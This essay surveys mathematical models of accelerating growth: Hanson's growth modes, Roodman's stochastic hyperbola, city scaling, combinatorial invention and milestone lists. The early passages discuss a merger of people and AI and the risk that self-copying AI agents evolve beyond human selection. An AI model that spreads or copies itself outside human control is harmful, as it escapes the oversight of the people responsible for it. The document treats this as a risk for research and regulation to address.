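Rainey considers a merger of people alone practically impossible, because individuals would gain by breaking the rules. He thinks people and AI could merge soon, however, and compares this to the origin of the complex cell, when two different organisms came to reproduce together. If a law required everyone to carry an AI device and copy its contents to a new device for each child, children would inherit their parents' AI along with their genes. Parents already hand down phones with their apps. Pairs of a person and an AI that worked well together would leave more descendants, and selection would make the partners increasingly dependent on each other. Rainey worries that a government or religious group could use such a system to shape behaviour over generations.

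The mechanism is sound, but very slow compared with software. At 25 years per human generation, a century allows only four rounds of selection, while developers replace AI models many times in a decade. According to *Cognition spaces* (2026), any selection on pairs of people and AI would also take place "over extended timescales", under pressures that human values might have little influence on. A pair that evolved together would not necessarily be a single thinker, and Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation it would need to count as one.

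AI systems might instead evolve without human partners, as Szathmáry, Viktor Müller and Luc Steels warned in a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI". Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, summarise the argument that digital systems now have the ingredients of natural selection: copying, inheritance, variation and unequal success. The danger, on this argument, depends on whether people choose which systems to copy, as breeders do, or the systems spread in an open environment. Rana and Singh want regulators to define measurable thresholds for this danger. Boudry, a critic, accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thinks Szathmáry and his colleagues overstate how near it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that uncertainty about a grave and irreversible danger is no reason to delay precautions.

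The agents that Evans and colleagues describe can already copy themselves and take on different tasks. They come closer than any human society to meeting the biologists' requirement of reproduction, so natural selection might favour lineages of agents over the mixed society that contains them. This possibility complicates the hopeful version of the theory.

### Could a society of agents explode?

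A society of agents can also undergo runaway growth, although Evans and colleagues present the social picture as an alternative to a runaway machine. In the growth model of fully automated research, growth is faster than exponential if λ, which falls when researchers duplicate one another's work, is greater than β, which reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that β is 0.7. If poorly organised agents have a λ of 0.6, growth is slower than exponential. If better institutions raised λ to 0.8, growth would become faster than exponential, so good organisation could start the explosion. A reform that only made every agent 20 percent more productive would speed up research but leave λ and β unchanged.

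Evans and colleagues write that intelligence will grow "like a city", but they give no equation or rate of their own. In West's model, cities grow explosively until resources run out. If the output of agents likewise rose in proportion to their number raised to the power 1.2, each doubling of their number would raise output per agent by 15 percent, and they could use the surplus to run more agents. Nobody has shown that large societies of agents work this way, and the costs of coordination might grow faster than the benefits.

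The speed of growth would depend heavily on what people do in such a society. Evans and colleagues want people to remain part of its institutions and share in its decisions. If every round of improvement had to wait for a human committee, the committee's pace would largely determine how fast growth could be. But a company or state that removed the committee would move faster than its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues describe this competitive pressure in their account of gradual disempowerment.

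## Economic growth in steps and by recombination

Economists, physicists and biologists have written growth equations for whole economies, for cities and for the stock of inventions. Growth accelerates in all of these models, and none of them needs a machine that redesigns itself.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) quantifies the idea that the economy grows in steps, using 54 estimates of world output over two million years. The early estimates are essentially estimates of population, since income per person stayed close to subsistence until a few centuries ago.

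Hanson fitted the series with three "modes", each growing exponentially at its own rate. To join an old mode with output x to a new one with output y, he used

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the two outputs add up. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a close to 0 makes it very gradual. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and 0.094 for the change to industry, which complemented farming. The table also includes the growth of the largest animal brains, which Hanson used as a rough comparison for the time before people.

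| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed relative to the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | Not known |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

If a further growth mode outpaced industry by as much as farming outpaced foraging, output would double every 6.3/246 years, or about 9 days. If it outpaced industry by as much as industry outpaced farming, output would double every 16 days, and the world economy would grow more than seven-million-fold in a year.

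To estimate the date of the change, Hanson assumed that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. Output doubled about nine times under foraging and between seven and eight times under farming. By that standard, the industrial mode should have ended in 1976 or 1996. Using the 16 doublings of brain size instead gives 2072, and other ways of counting give dates up to 2120.

Only two of these transitions took place within the human economy, so the forecast rests on two ratios, or three if the one for brains is included, though it measures something else. The foraging rate is also uncertain, because the series has just two estimates from before 10,000 BC. The result depends heavily on how the modes are joined. When Hanson added exponentials together, he needed four, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The average error was almost the same, at 1.8 percent instead of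 1.7, but the next doubling time could be anything from three weeks to four years. In the December 2000 version of the paper, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

Two decades of later data count against the version Hanson preferred. His formula, in which industry is still taking over from farming, implies that output should have grown 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. Hanson himself had found a similar weakness when he fitted the model to data up to 1900. It predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century and the four-exponential version predicted 35-fold, while actual growth was 37-fold.

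Hanson later restated the argument in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, using a present doubling time of about 15 years and past accelerations of 60 and 250 times. He estimated that the doubling time after the next acceleration would be a week to a month, although dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months.

Hanson thought AI was the most likely cause of the next mode. He argued that a breakthrough in one sector, such as energy or farming, could not speed up the whole economy much, because each sector is a small part of it. Labour is different because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. If machines could do most mental work, companies could make new workers far faster than people can raise and educate children, and the cost of those workers would fall along with the cost of computing. Hanson expected these workers to be software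 copies of scanned human brains. Developers have since made much more progress by training models on text, but the economic argument applies to both kinds of AI. Unlike Good's argument, it does not require machines to surpass people or to design their own successors.

### Roodman's single random process

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tries the opposite assumption, that one process has driven growth all along and speeds up as the economy gets larger. It starts in 10,000 BC with four million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each, for a world output of $1.6 billion. By 2019, world output was $74 trillion.

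Roodman added random shocks to the hyperbolic growth law, so that a plague or a burst of invention alters everything that follows. In one of 20 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC, output reached infinity by 3000 BC, while in others it still had not by AD 5000. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such histories. In simulations starting from 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range of 16 years either side.

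He had hoped that randomness would make infinity avoidable, but the calculated chance of never reaching it was 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure is only valid if the model has the right form, so it is very weak evidence about the real economy.

In a more useful test, Roodman fitted the model only to the data before a given year and checked where the next observation fell among the simulated paths. If the model were right, the observations would be scattered evenly from low to high. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the next two observations, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th. The four observations since 1990 were all low. He concluded that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. He could not tell whether the slowdown is permanent or a pause of a century or so.

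The nineteenth-century break favours Hanson's view that growth changes in steps. Hanson also reported that a simple hyperbola fitted his data badly, with an average error of 10 percent and a singularity date of 2004. But his series was much longer than Roodman's, and his hyperbola had no random shocks, so the two results are hard to compare. *A note on historical economic growth* treats both readings as possible, which seems right given how rough the pre-1800 figures are.

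Roodman's model has a clearer mechanism than Hanson's. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. It invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. If investment grows in step with output, each input then rises by 4, from 2 to 6, and output becomes 6 × 6, or 36. The inputs follow the same sequence of 1, 2, 6, 42 as in the earlier example of AI capability with r = 2. The acceleration comes from technology, because everyone can use an idea at once. Kremer's loop between population and technology is a special case, in which people are the main input that growth increases.

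The demographic transition weakened that loop. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* explains how AI could replace it. If machines can do the work of people, more output pays for more machines, which produce more output. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that the results of such models are very sensitive to how much output rises when the number of machines doubles. Growth eventually slows if output slightly less than doubles, and becomes hyperbolic if output slightly more than doubles. This is a good reason to distrust any precise forecast, including one of permanent exponential growth, which requires output to exactly double.

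Roodman does not expect infinite output, because the time new technology takes to spread is enough to rule it out. Ord reached the same conclusion from generation times. But Roodman thinks that if the old pattern continues, there will be another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI. AI may therefore continue a process that began thousands of years before computers. When he added natural resources that growth uses up to his model, output rose steeply and then collapsed, so the same feedback can lead to a crash.

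### Cities that have to keep innovating

The complexity disaster that Sandberg described comes from Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, whose co-authors include West. They compared hundreds of cities in the United States, China and Europe and found that many quantities Y depend on a city's population N in the same way:

Y = Y₀ × N^β

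Y₀ is a constant that sets the general level, and the exponent β determines how the quantity changes with city size. If β is 1, a city twice as large has twice as much of it. Infrastructure has exponents of around 0.8, because more people can share each road and cable. Wealth, invention and other products of social contact have exponents of about 1.1 to 1.3.

| Quantity | Exponent β | Change per person in a city twice as large |
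|---|---|---|
| New patents, US | 1.27 | +21% |
| Serious crimes, US | 1.16 | +12% |
| Total wages, US | 1.12 | +9% |
| Housing units, US | 1.00 | 0% |
| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | −11% |
| Petrol stations, US | 0.77 | −15% |

Bettencourt and colleagues then turned this comparison between cities into a theory of how one city grows. A city spends its resources on two things. It needs R per year to maintain each resident, and E to add a new one. Whatever maintenance does not use goes into growth:

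N′ = (Y₀/E) × N^β − (R/E) × N

Dividing by N gives the percentage growth rate, (Y₀/E) × N^(β−1) − R/E. When β is below 1, this rate falls as the city grows, and the population levels off. When β is 1, growth is exponential. When β is above 1, output per person rises with population, so the growth rate rises without limit and the population would reach infinity at a finite date.

Suppose that a city produces 40 percent more than it needs for maintenance, that adding a resident takes as many resources as maintaining one for 20 years, and that β is 1.2. The city grows by 2 percent a year at first, and the equation gives an infinite population after 125 years. With the same constants, this takes 60 years for a city ten times as large and 33 years for one a hundred times as large. The simple rule that each tenfold increase in size reduces the time to 63 percent of its previous value underestimates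 these reductions because it ignores maintenance, but it becomes more accurate as cities get larger.

When resources run short, the feedback runs in reverse. Once output falls below what the city needs for maintenance, the city shrinks, output per person falls, and the shortage worsens until the city collapses. A major innovation can prevent this by changing the constants, which starts a new growth curve, but because the city is now larger, it reaches that curve's singular date sooner. Bettencourt and colleagues estimate that a large city typically has a few decades to find each innovation, and that this interval shortens each time.

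Tight estimates from hundreds of cities strongly support the exponents. The cycles have much less support, mainly from the history of New York, which grew in successively shorter bursts that match a β of 1.09.

A snapshot of many cities also does not show how one city will change over time. If large cities benefit from their size in the way the equation describes, they should usually grow faster than small ones. *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize* (Musso, Rybski and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 99 countries from 1975 to 2025, and in the United States back to 1850. Dirk Helbing worked on both this study and the one from 2007. In the less urbanised countries, cities of more than a million people outgrew the national average by 7.3 percent, but in the more urbanised ones they only matched it. This fading advantage is the opposite of runaway growth, although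 the study measured population rather than wealth or innovation and did not test the growth equation.

One possible reason is that the equation treats the cost of a resident as fixed, whereas Bettencourt and colleagues found that housing costs rise with city size roughly as fast as wealth does. If the costs of maintaining and adding a resident both rose in proportion to output per person, they would use up the extra wealth and growth would only be exponential. City boundaries also matter, because including thinly populated outskirts often pushes the exponents for infrastructure closer to 1, according to *Intra-settlement scaling across the urban–rural continuum*.

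The 2007 model does not include AI. AI could count as one of the major innovations that restart growth, but in the model it would sustain growth only temporarily, and for less time than the previous innovation. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (2022) extends the idea from cities to whole civilisations. This is a much larger extrapolation than going from many cities to a single city, because there is only one global civilisation to measure.

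### New inventions from old ones

Bettencourt's model of cities requires innovations but includes no mechanism for producing them. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed one in his theory of the adjacent possible, in which people make new things by combining existing ones, so each invention makes others possible. The aeroplane, for example, combined a glider with a petrol engine, and nobody could have built one before both existed.

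Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, studied the mathematics. In the simplest version, M is the number of inventions, and in each step people turn a fixed share α of all possible combinations into new ones:

M(next) = M + α × (2^M − M − 1)

The term in brackets is the number of combinations of two or more items. Three items give 4 combinations, four give 11, ten give 1,013 and twenty give more than a million. Each new item at least doubles the number.

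Starting with two items and an α of 0.01, the equation gives these values. The fractions make sense only as averages.

| Step | Number of inventions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 2.6 |
| 60 | 3.4 |
| 70 | 4.2 |
| 80 | 8.1 |
| 81 | 10.6 |
| 82 | 26 |
| 83 | About 700,000 |
| 84 | A number with more than 200,000 digits |

The number of inventions takes about 68 steps to double from two to four, and 16 steps later it exceeds anything physically possible, even though the process stays the same. The values remain finite because the equation moves in steps, but the continuous version has a mathematical singularity.

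To address the objection that combinations of many parts rarely work, Cortês and colleagues ran a version of their model in which each additional part makes success 100 times less likely. This delayed the explosion but didn't prevent it. Even if people could combine only two items at a time, the number of combinations would grow roughly as M², so growth would still be hyperbolic.

Losses make more of a difference. If people forget or abandon a share μ of inventions in each step, the stock dies out when μ is above a critical value, which is 0.005 in the example. Below that value, the explosion still comes, but later. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) added chance to the model. Its runs started with ten items. Without losses, the explosion came after 242 steps on average. With a loss rate of 1 percent, three of ten runs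 died out and seven exploded.

*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) uses the equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. Other scholars have credited Protestant beliefs, English institutions or a new respect for commerce. Koppl and colleagues argue that no special cause was needed, because people had been tinkering in the same way for at least 200,000 years and a sudden rise was bound to come eventually, in England or elsewhere. They argue that although rulers have often seized or suppressed inventions, this lowers the chance of success and so delays the rise without stopping it.

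Koppl and colleagues' claim that the rise was certain depends on leaving out separate losses of inventions. With losses, a small stock of inventions can disappear before it takes off, much as complex skills did in Tasmania. The model's match to world output from AD 1 to 2015 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model has nine adjustable values and takes population from historical records, so part of the rise in output was already in the input data.

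There is little direct evidence about inventions. Steel and colleagues cite perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool 2.6 million years ago, several hundred by the end of the last ice age, thousands of kinds of goods in Mesopotamia and billions today. They say the equation fits this pattern "at least qualitatively", but concede that growth could instead have sped up because of particular changes such as mass production and international trade. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) claims that the equation also roughly describes the growing complexity of molecules over 13.8 billion years and of living species over four billion. Such a loose fit to such different histories mainly shows that many things rise slowly and then quickly, a pattern that a hyperbola would also match.

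The equation is of little use for forecasting either. In one variant, people also improve single inventions without combining them. The number of inventions then grows by a steady 1 percent per step until about step 210, when it suddenly explodes. Cortês and colleagues stress that the earlier part of the curve gives essentially no warning. Steady growth would therefore neither rule out a later explosion nor be evidence for one. Koppl and colleagues decline to predict whether there will be a technological singularity. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) notes that in some related models, the ageing of older inventions prevents the explosion.

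Kauffman and his colleagues do not include AI in their equation. A chatbot would be another recombination, since it joins neural networks, fast chips and the text of the internet. AI could also raise α by finding and testing combinations. Raising α from 0.0001 to 0.01 shortens the wait in the two-item example from about 7,800 steps to 85. In the model, the explosion would still happen without this increase, but later.

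In practice AI might matter more than that, because the equation leaves out the inventors. Between steps 82 and 83 of the example, they would have to go through more than 70 million combinations and turn about 700,000 of them into working inventions. A real society would have too few inventors long before then, and growth would slow to the pace of their work. Cortês and colleagues suggest adding such a limit but leave it for later research. Automated researchers would raise the limit, although many combinations would still need physical testing.

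## Do lists of milestones measure acceleration?

Kurzweil, Korotayev and Modis all used the milestones Modis collected, yet they reached different conclusions. Kurzweil expects the acceleration to continue, Korotayev thinks it is ending, and Modis thinks complexity has peaked. One of them may have found the right curve. But the dates may also reflect how people remember the past, because anyone who knows recent centuries in more detail than remote ones would write a similar list.

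### How memory can produce a hyperbola

Suppose that each milestone lies q times closer to some date than the one before. If one milestone falls x years before that date, the next falls x/q years before it, and the gap between them is x(q − 1)/q. The macrodevelopment rate is one divided by the gap:

rate = C/x, where C = q/(q − 1)

Suppose the time remaining until a fixed date, x, shrinks by a factor of q from each milestone to the next. The rate of milestones then follows Korotayev's hyperbola, a constant divided by x, and the exponent of x is exactly 1 for any q. If q is 2, the milestones could fall 800, 400, 200 and 100 years before the date. The gaps are then 400, 200 and 100 years, so the rates per year are 1/400, 1/200 and 1/100, or 2/800, 2/400 and 2/200. Korotayev's constant of 2.054 corresponds to a q of 2.054/1.054, or about 1.95, so each milestone lies roughly half as far from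 2029 as the one before.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggests how such spacing could arise without any acceleration. People and societies may give equal amounts of memory to stretches of time that get exponentially longer towards the past. Events from four to eight lifetimes ago would then get about as much memory as events from two to four lifetimes ago. A list with one remembered milestone from each such stretch would have a q of about 2 and a singular date close to the day it was written.

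This record could arise even if important events have always happened at the same rate. Suppose an event's chance of getting onto a list is inversely proportional to its age. At a steady rate, twice as many events would have happened between 2,000 and 4,000 years ago as between 1,000 and 2,000 years ago, but each would be about half as likely to make the list. Both periods would therefore contribute the same number of milestones, and this spacing gives a hyperbola.

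Schmidhuber had drawn up such a list himself. It runs from the spread of modern humans to the World Wide Web, and each entry is half as far from 2040 as the one before, with an error of not much more than 10 percent. The list's C is 2, almost the same as Korotayev's. Schmidhuber warned readers to be skeptical of the list because he was born in 1963 and hoped to live to see the series end.

He also imagined a historian in 1525 who noticed that printing reached Europe around 1444, that Columbus reached America 48 years later, and that the Reformation began 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, history would converge around 1540. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, similarly criticized Kurzweil's claim that technology is near the "knee" of an exponential curve, where growth becomes explosive. When Modis drew the same exponential on four vertical scales, the apparent knee moved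 from time 70 to time 7. The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* describes the singularity as an illusion that always seems about to happen. The Technium reposted the essay after 20 years because people still thought they were living through a singularity.

### Why such lists fit so well

A high R-squared does not rule out this explanation. The table gives an invented list of nine milestones, the last of them 60 years before the singular date, and the gaps given by the best-fitting hyperbola (C = 1.76).

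| Years before the singular date | Years to the next milestone | Years according to the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 567,000 |
| 700,000 | 600,000 | 397,000 |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 57,000 |
| 60,000 | 51,000 | 34,000 |
| 9,000 | 4,000 | 5,100 |
| 5,000 | 4,200 | 2,800 |
| 800 | 300 | 450 |
| 500 | 440 | 280 |

The curve is off by more than a quarter for every gap. In four of seven cases, a gap is longer than the one before it, so the pace slowed. Yet R-squared is 0.97. Analysts usually fit such curves to logarithms, and the squared deviations of the rates' base-10 logarithms from their average add up to 10.56. The curve's squared errors add up to only 0.27, and 1 − 0.27/10.56 is 0.97. When rates differ by a factor of 2,000, an error of 50 percent barely lowers R-squared.

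There is also a limit to how badly the curve can fit. The gap after a milestone cannot be longer than the time left, x, because all later milestones have to fall within that time, so the rate is never below 1/x. It can be far above 1/x only if two milestones are very close together, and compilers tend to merge such pairs. Even 27 dates placed at random on a logarithmic scale from 10 billion years ago to 5 years ago would give an R-squared of about 0.97 on average.

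The fit to the real list also does little to determine the singular date. With the exponent fixed at 1, R-squared is 0.9989 for a date of 2029, 0.9986 for 2000 (the year from which Modis counts back), and 0.9981 for 2100. If memory had produced the spacing, one would expect a singular date of 2000, which fits almost as well as 2029.

Only the last few gaps affect the date noticeably. With C at 2.054, the 45-year gap after 1950 puts the singular date in 2042, while the 50-year gap after 1900 puts it in 2003. The choice between Kurzweil's, Korotayev's and Modis's forecasts depends on the same few gaps. A list-maker who rarely counts two milestones within one generation will find that the gaps stop shrinking near the present, as they do on Modis's list. The habits of list-makers could therefore produce both an apparent acceleration and an apparent peak.

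### Who chose the events

Kurzweil supported his case with a chart that pools 15 lists, all with the same general trend. Modis, who had collected the data, objected that Kurzweil was wrong to call the lists independent. One list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and Boyer had supplied another without dates, which Modis added. The other twelve lists in Modis's collection had strongly influenced both. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. The fifteenth list was the average of 13 of the others.

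Modis also complained that Kurzweil had not checked the data or estimated the errors, and that he treated R-squared as proof of quality. As a counterexample, Modis drew a line that had an R-squared of 1 with a set of points but clearly missed their trend. He also wrote that the uncertainties were too large to take his own comparison of an S-curve with an exponential seriously. In 2025 Modis used R-squared himself, but he added checks on slope and intercept that would catch the misfit in his example.

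Only Sagan's list covered the whole period from the Big Bang to the present with dates, and it shows how much a compiler's format matters. Sagan compressed 15 billion years into one calendar year, in which a day stands for 41 million years and a second for 475 years. His list has about one event per calendar day between 620 million and 41 million years ago, and about one per calendar second for the past 4,800 years. It shows acceleration only between these two stretches, where Sagan moves from days to hours, minutes and seconds. Modis noticed the pattern and treated it as a distortion caused by the calendar, but it also suggests that a compiler with equal slots to fill will find enough events for them.

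Merging events makes the spacing more regular. For his 2002 list, Modis sorted the dates into slots that widened geometrically towards the past, chosen so that each contained one cluster, which became a milestone. If every slot is twice as wide as the next and none is empty, each milestone will be about half as far from the present as the one before it, whatever events the slots contain. But Modis says he chose the slots only after plotting the dates on ordinary scales, and the separate lists had a similar trend before he combined them. Merging therefore did not create the trend, but it helps explain why his list has an R-squared of 0.999 when random dates would give 0.97.

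Modis's list combines the Cambrian explosion (a burst of new animal forms) with the first land plants, insects, amphibians, trees and reptiles in one milestone, dated to 430 million years ago. The next milestone comes 220 million years later. Sagan's list has seven entries for the same events, about 40 million years apart. Counting the events separately would make the rate about five times as high and put this period far above Korotayev's curve. Modis described the major events of the period as roughly comparable in importance.

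Averaging the dates in a cluster also moves events away from their actual dates. Modis acknowledges that some are "dated somewhat off", such as the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, which happened about 66 million years ago but is listed at 54.6 million. In his 2025 data, the First World War belongs to a cluster dated to 1896. Modis found a close fit with both his 2002 and 2025 lists, although *Homo sapiens* and the domestication of fire are in opposite orders. The 2002 list put *Homo sapiens* at 555,000 years ago and fire at 325,000, while the 2025 list put fire at 700,000 and *Homo sapiens* at 300,000.

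The biologist P. Z. Myers objected to what Kurzweil counts as an innovation. Kurzweil's chart includes the appearance of mammals, primates and humans, which are branching points in our own family tree. Myers pointed out that the ancestry of the cow, which is the same as ours for the first few billion years of the chart, has similar divisions. A cow's list might run from mammals to hoofed mammals, ruminants, wild oxen and domestic cattle, and its entries would also get closer together towards the present.

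Modis had already conceded that his list takes a human point of view, and argued that in a way no other point of view matters. Focusing on humans is reasonable, since primates went on to build cities. But six of the 27 milestones Korotayev used, from the first primates to *Homo sapiens*, are steps towards one species, so their spacing partly measures how closely other animals are related to us rather than how fast life was changing.

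### Are the most important events safe from bias?

Modis himself raised the problem of recency bias in a 2012 book, where he asked whether there might be no acceleration at all, since fewer events stand out the further back one looks. He wrote that this effect alone could explain the apparent acceleration, and he kept the passage despite the editor's strong objections.

By 2025 he thought the bias was small because people are unlikely to forget the few most important events in 700,000 years, and because his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period short enough for people to remember every event that important. He thought it equally unlikely that anyone had overlooked a recent milestone, because people recognised most such milestones immediately, including the Internet and AI.

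This is a reasonable answer to the worry about forgetting, at least for recent centuries, but it doesn't address the opposite error of overrating what is new. Historians have had more than 500 years to judge the importance of printing, but Modis counted AI as a milestone two years after the date he gives it. Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 would have recognised the importance of the Reformation at once, but would also have included other recent events that hardly anyone remembers now.

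### Does the second list settle it?

Korotayev's first reply to the doubts is that Panov and Modis worked independently and shared no sources. Only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date on both lists. Neither man had tried to fit Korotayev's equation, so neither could have adjusted his dates to suit it. Panov's English paper added four articles from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, also one of Modis's sources, so Korotayev used the earlier Russian version.

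The comparison rules out copying but not a shared bias. Both men looked back from about the year 2000. Panov's list also largely follows the standard periods of geology, archaeology and history: the Palaeozoic, Mesozoic and Cenozoic eras, the cultures of the Stone Age, antiquity, the Middle Ages and the modern period. Russian and Western scholars use the same periods, which are shorter in recent times because more evidence survives. Some of the boundaries mark real upheavals, such as mass extinctions, but the textbook periods are still a common source that neither bibliography would list.

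The similarity between the two constants is also unsurprising, because C depends mostly on how many milestones a compiler chooses. Going from 10 billion to 34 years before the singular date in 20 equal steps on a logarithmic scale requires a q of 2.65, which gives a C of 1.61. With 30 steps, q is 1.92 and C is 2.09. An evenly spaced list of about this length will therefore have a C of roughly 2 whoever compiles it, and Modis had asked Boyer for 25 milestones.

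### Population as an outside check

Korotayev's stronger reply is that world population followed von Foerster's hyperbola, a curve of the same kind, until the early 1970s. Population figures don't depend on judgments of importance, so the bias that affects milestones cannot explain this curve. The figures before 1950 are historians' estimates, and the early ones are rough. But rough estimates would not by themselves form a hyperbola, so population growth did accelerate.

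It is less clear that this supports the milestones. Korotayev's two equations have the same form, but one describes the number of people and the other the rate at which milestones occur. He notes that the curves differ when one compares like with like. The yearly increase in population is proportional to 1/(t* − t)², while the rate of milestones is proportional to 1/(t* − t). The total number of milestones, n, rises only with a logarithm:

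n = A − C ln(t* − t)

Here A is a constant. Someone whose memory worked as Schmidhuber suggests would compile a list that fits the same formula, since a milestone's place on the list would depend on the logarithm of its age.

Fomin calculated that population grew between milestones by about the same factor as the intervals shrank, which seemed to connect the two curves. But if population is K/x, with K constant, moving from x to x/q always multiplies it by q. Any list with this logarithmic spacing would therefore pass Fomin's test, even if memory alone produced the spacing. Korotayev himself advises against taking the near-identical singular dates of population and the milestones too seriously, because he thinks coincidence played a large part.

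### What a fair test would require

A fair test would fix the criteria for a milestone, including a rule for when two events count as one, before anyone looked at the dates. This would be difficult. *A Simple, Compatible, and Extensible Big History Framework and Periodization* notes that scientists have not yet explained transitions such as the origin of life, and that definitions change as science advances. *Big History and Singularity as Metaphors, Hypotheses, and Predictions* asks whether geological, biological and social evolution can form a single sequence at all. The test should therefore also examine each kind of evolution separately.

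Specialists who did not know the hypothesis would then rate the events, with equal numbers of specialists for each period. Modis met part of this requirement in 2002, because most of the lists he used came from people who had other purposes, such as teaching. His 2025 paper was less blind, because the four outside scientists who suggested individual milestones saw the existing list first. Each proposed only one or two additions.

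Simulated lists would show how strongly a good fit supports acceleration. A researcher could generate thousands of histories, some steady and some accelerating, remove old events at various rates to imitate forgetting, merge the rest as Modis did, and fit Korotayev's curve to each list. An R-squared of 0.999 for real lists would be no evidence of acceleration if steady histories often gave the same result. Korotayev's case would be much stronger if only accelerating histories fit that well.

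Milestone lists drawn from old encyclopaedias could provide another test. If history has been accelerating towards a date near 2029, lists from encyclopaedias of 1700, 1800 and 1900 should all point to roughly that date, though with wide margins of error. If memory is responsible for the apparent acceleration, each list should point to a date soon after its own publication. Korotayev's comparison with Panov and Modis's check on Coren's list can't distinguish between these explanations, because all three lists date from the same period. Adams wrote much earlier, but his results are split. His date of 1921 was only twelve years after he wrote, which supports the memory explanation, while his date of 2025 is close to Korotayev's, which supports real acceleration.

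## Is change speeding up or slowing down?

The rival curves differ enough in their predictions that the years since 2023 can begin to test them. If AI was a milestone in 2023, as Modis holds, and Korotayev's hyperbola continued from there, the rate of major shifts in 2023 would be 2.054/(2029 − 2023), or 0.34 a year. The next shift would have arrived after about three years, around the end of 2025, and another would come in mid-2027. On Modis's curve, the next milestone comes 27 years after 2023.

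Korotayev expects his curve to bend and thinks it began to do so in the 1970s, so a string of major shifts before 2029 would surprise him as much as it would Modis. Whether such a shift has happened is again a matter of judgement, but records of research, economic output and AI performance depend less on anyone's list of milestones. By December 2026, AI systems had improved faster than most forecasters expected, while output and profits had hardly responded.

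### Research that needs ever more people

The best-known evidence for a slowdown comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom and Charles Jones and two co-authors. It defines research productivity as a technology's percentage growth divided by the number of researchers working on it. Its most famous figure, cited in the Korea Times opinion piece *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), is the 18-fold rise since the early 1970s in the number of researchers needed to keep computer chips improving. This means research productivity in chips halved a little over four times, or about once per decade in the period the paper covers.

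Chips kept improving as fast as before because companies hired enough researchers to offset the fall in research productivity. Growth equals research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers, so progress slows only when the workforce can no longer grow fast enough to make up for falling productivity. That becomes more likely as population growth declines. This is a mechanism for the slowdown Korotayev describes, as long as research depends on human researchers.

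The measure also builds in the assumption that steady progress is exponential. If 100 researchers add 10 units a year to a technology that stands at 100 units, it grows by 10 percent. If they still add 10 units a year when it has reached 1,000, it grows by 1 percent, and research productivity has fallen by nine-tenths even though each researcher contributes as much as before. Bloom's result shows that steady exponential growth takes more and more researchers, but they may each still be discovering as much as they used to.

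### The dispute over disruptive papers

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked for a change in the kind of discovery. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), they analysed about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their index rests on the idea that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors obsolete, so that later authors cite it without citing the work it built on:

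disruptiveness = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite only the paper, b the number that cite both the paper and its references, and c the number that cite only the references. If a, b and c are 6, 2 and 2, the score is 0.4. Scores range from −1 to 1. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score for papers fell by more than 90 percent.

Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) replied that gaps in the database drive the decline. If the database has no references for a paper, it can't record later papers as citing those references, so b and c are zero and the paper automatically scores 1. Older records have more such gaps. If a tenth of early papers had no recorded references and all other papers scored zero, the average would start at 0.1 and drop to zero as record-keeping improved, without any change in science. Park and his co-authors answered that a decline remains after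 they allow for this, and the dispute continues.

Their more relevant finding is that the number of highly disruptive works per year stayed roughly constant while the number of ordinary ones grew enormously. A constant number of breakthroughs resembles the level curve that fits Modis's milestones about as well as his own curve does. It fits neither continued acceleration nor the decline in his curve. Their data end in 2010, long before AI systems could contribute to research.

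### A burst of solved problems

The clearest evidence that change is speeding up now comes from mathematics. The blog post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. That is an annual rate of 64, which is 16 times the previous single-year record of four.

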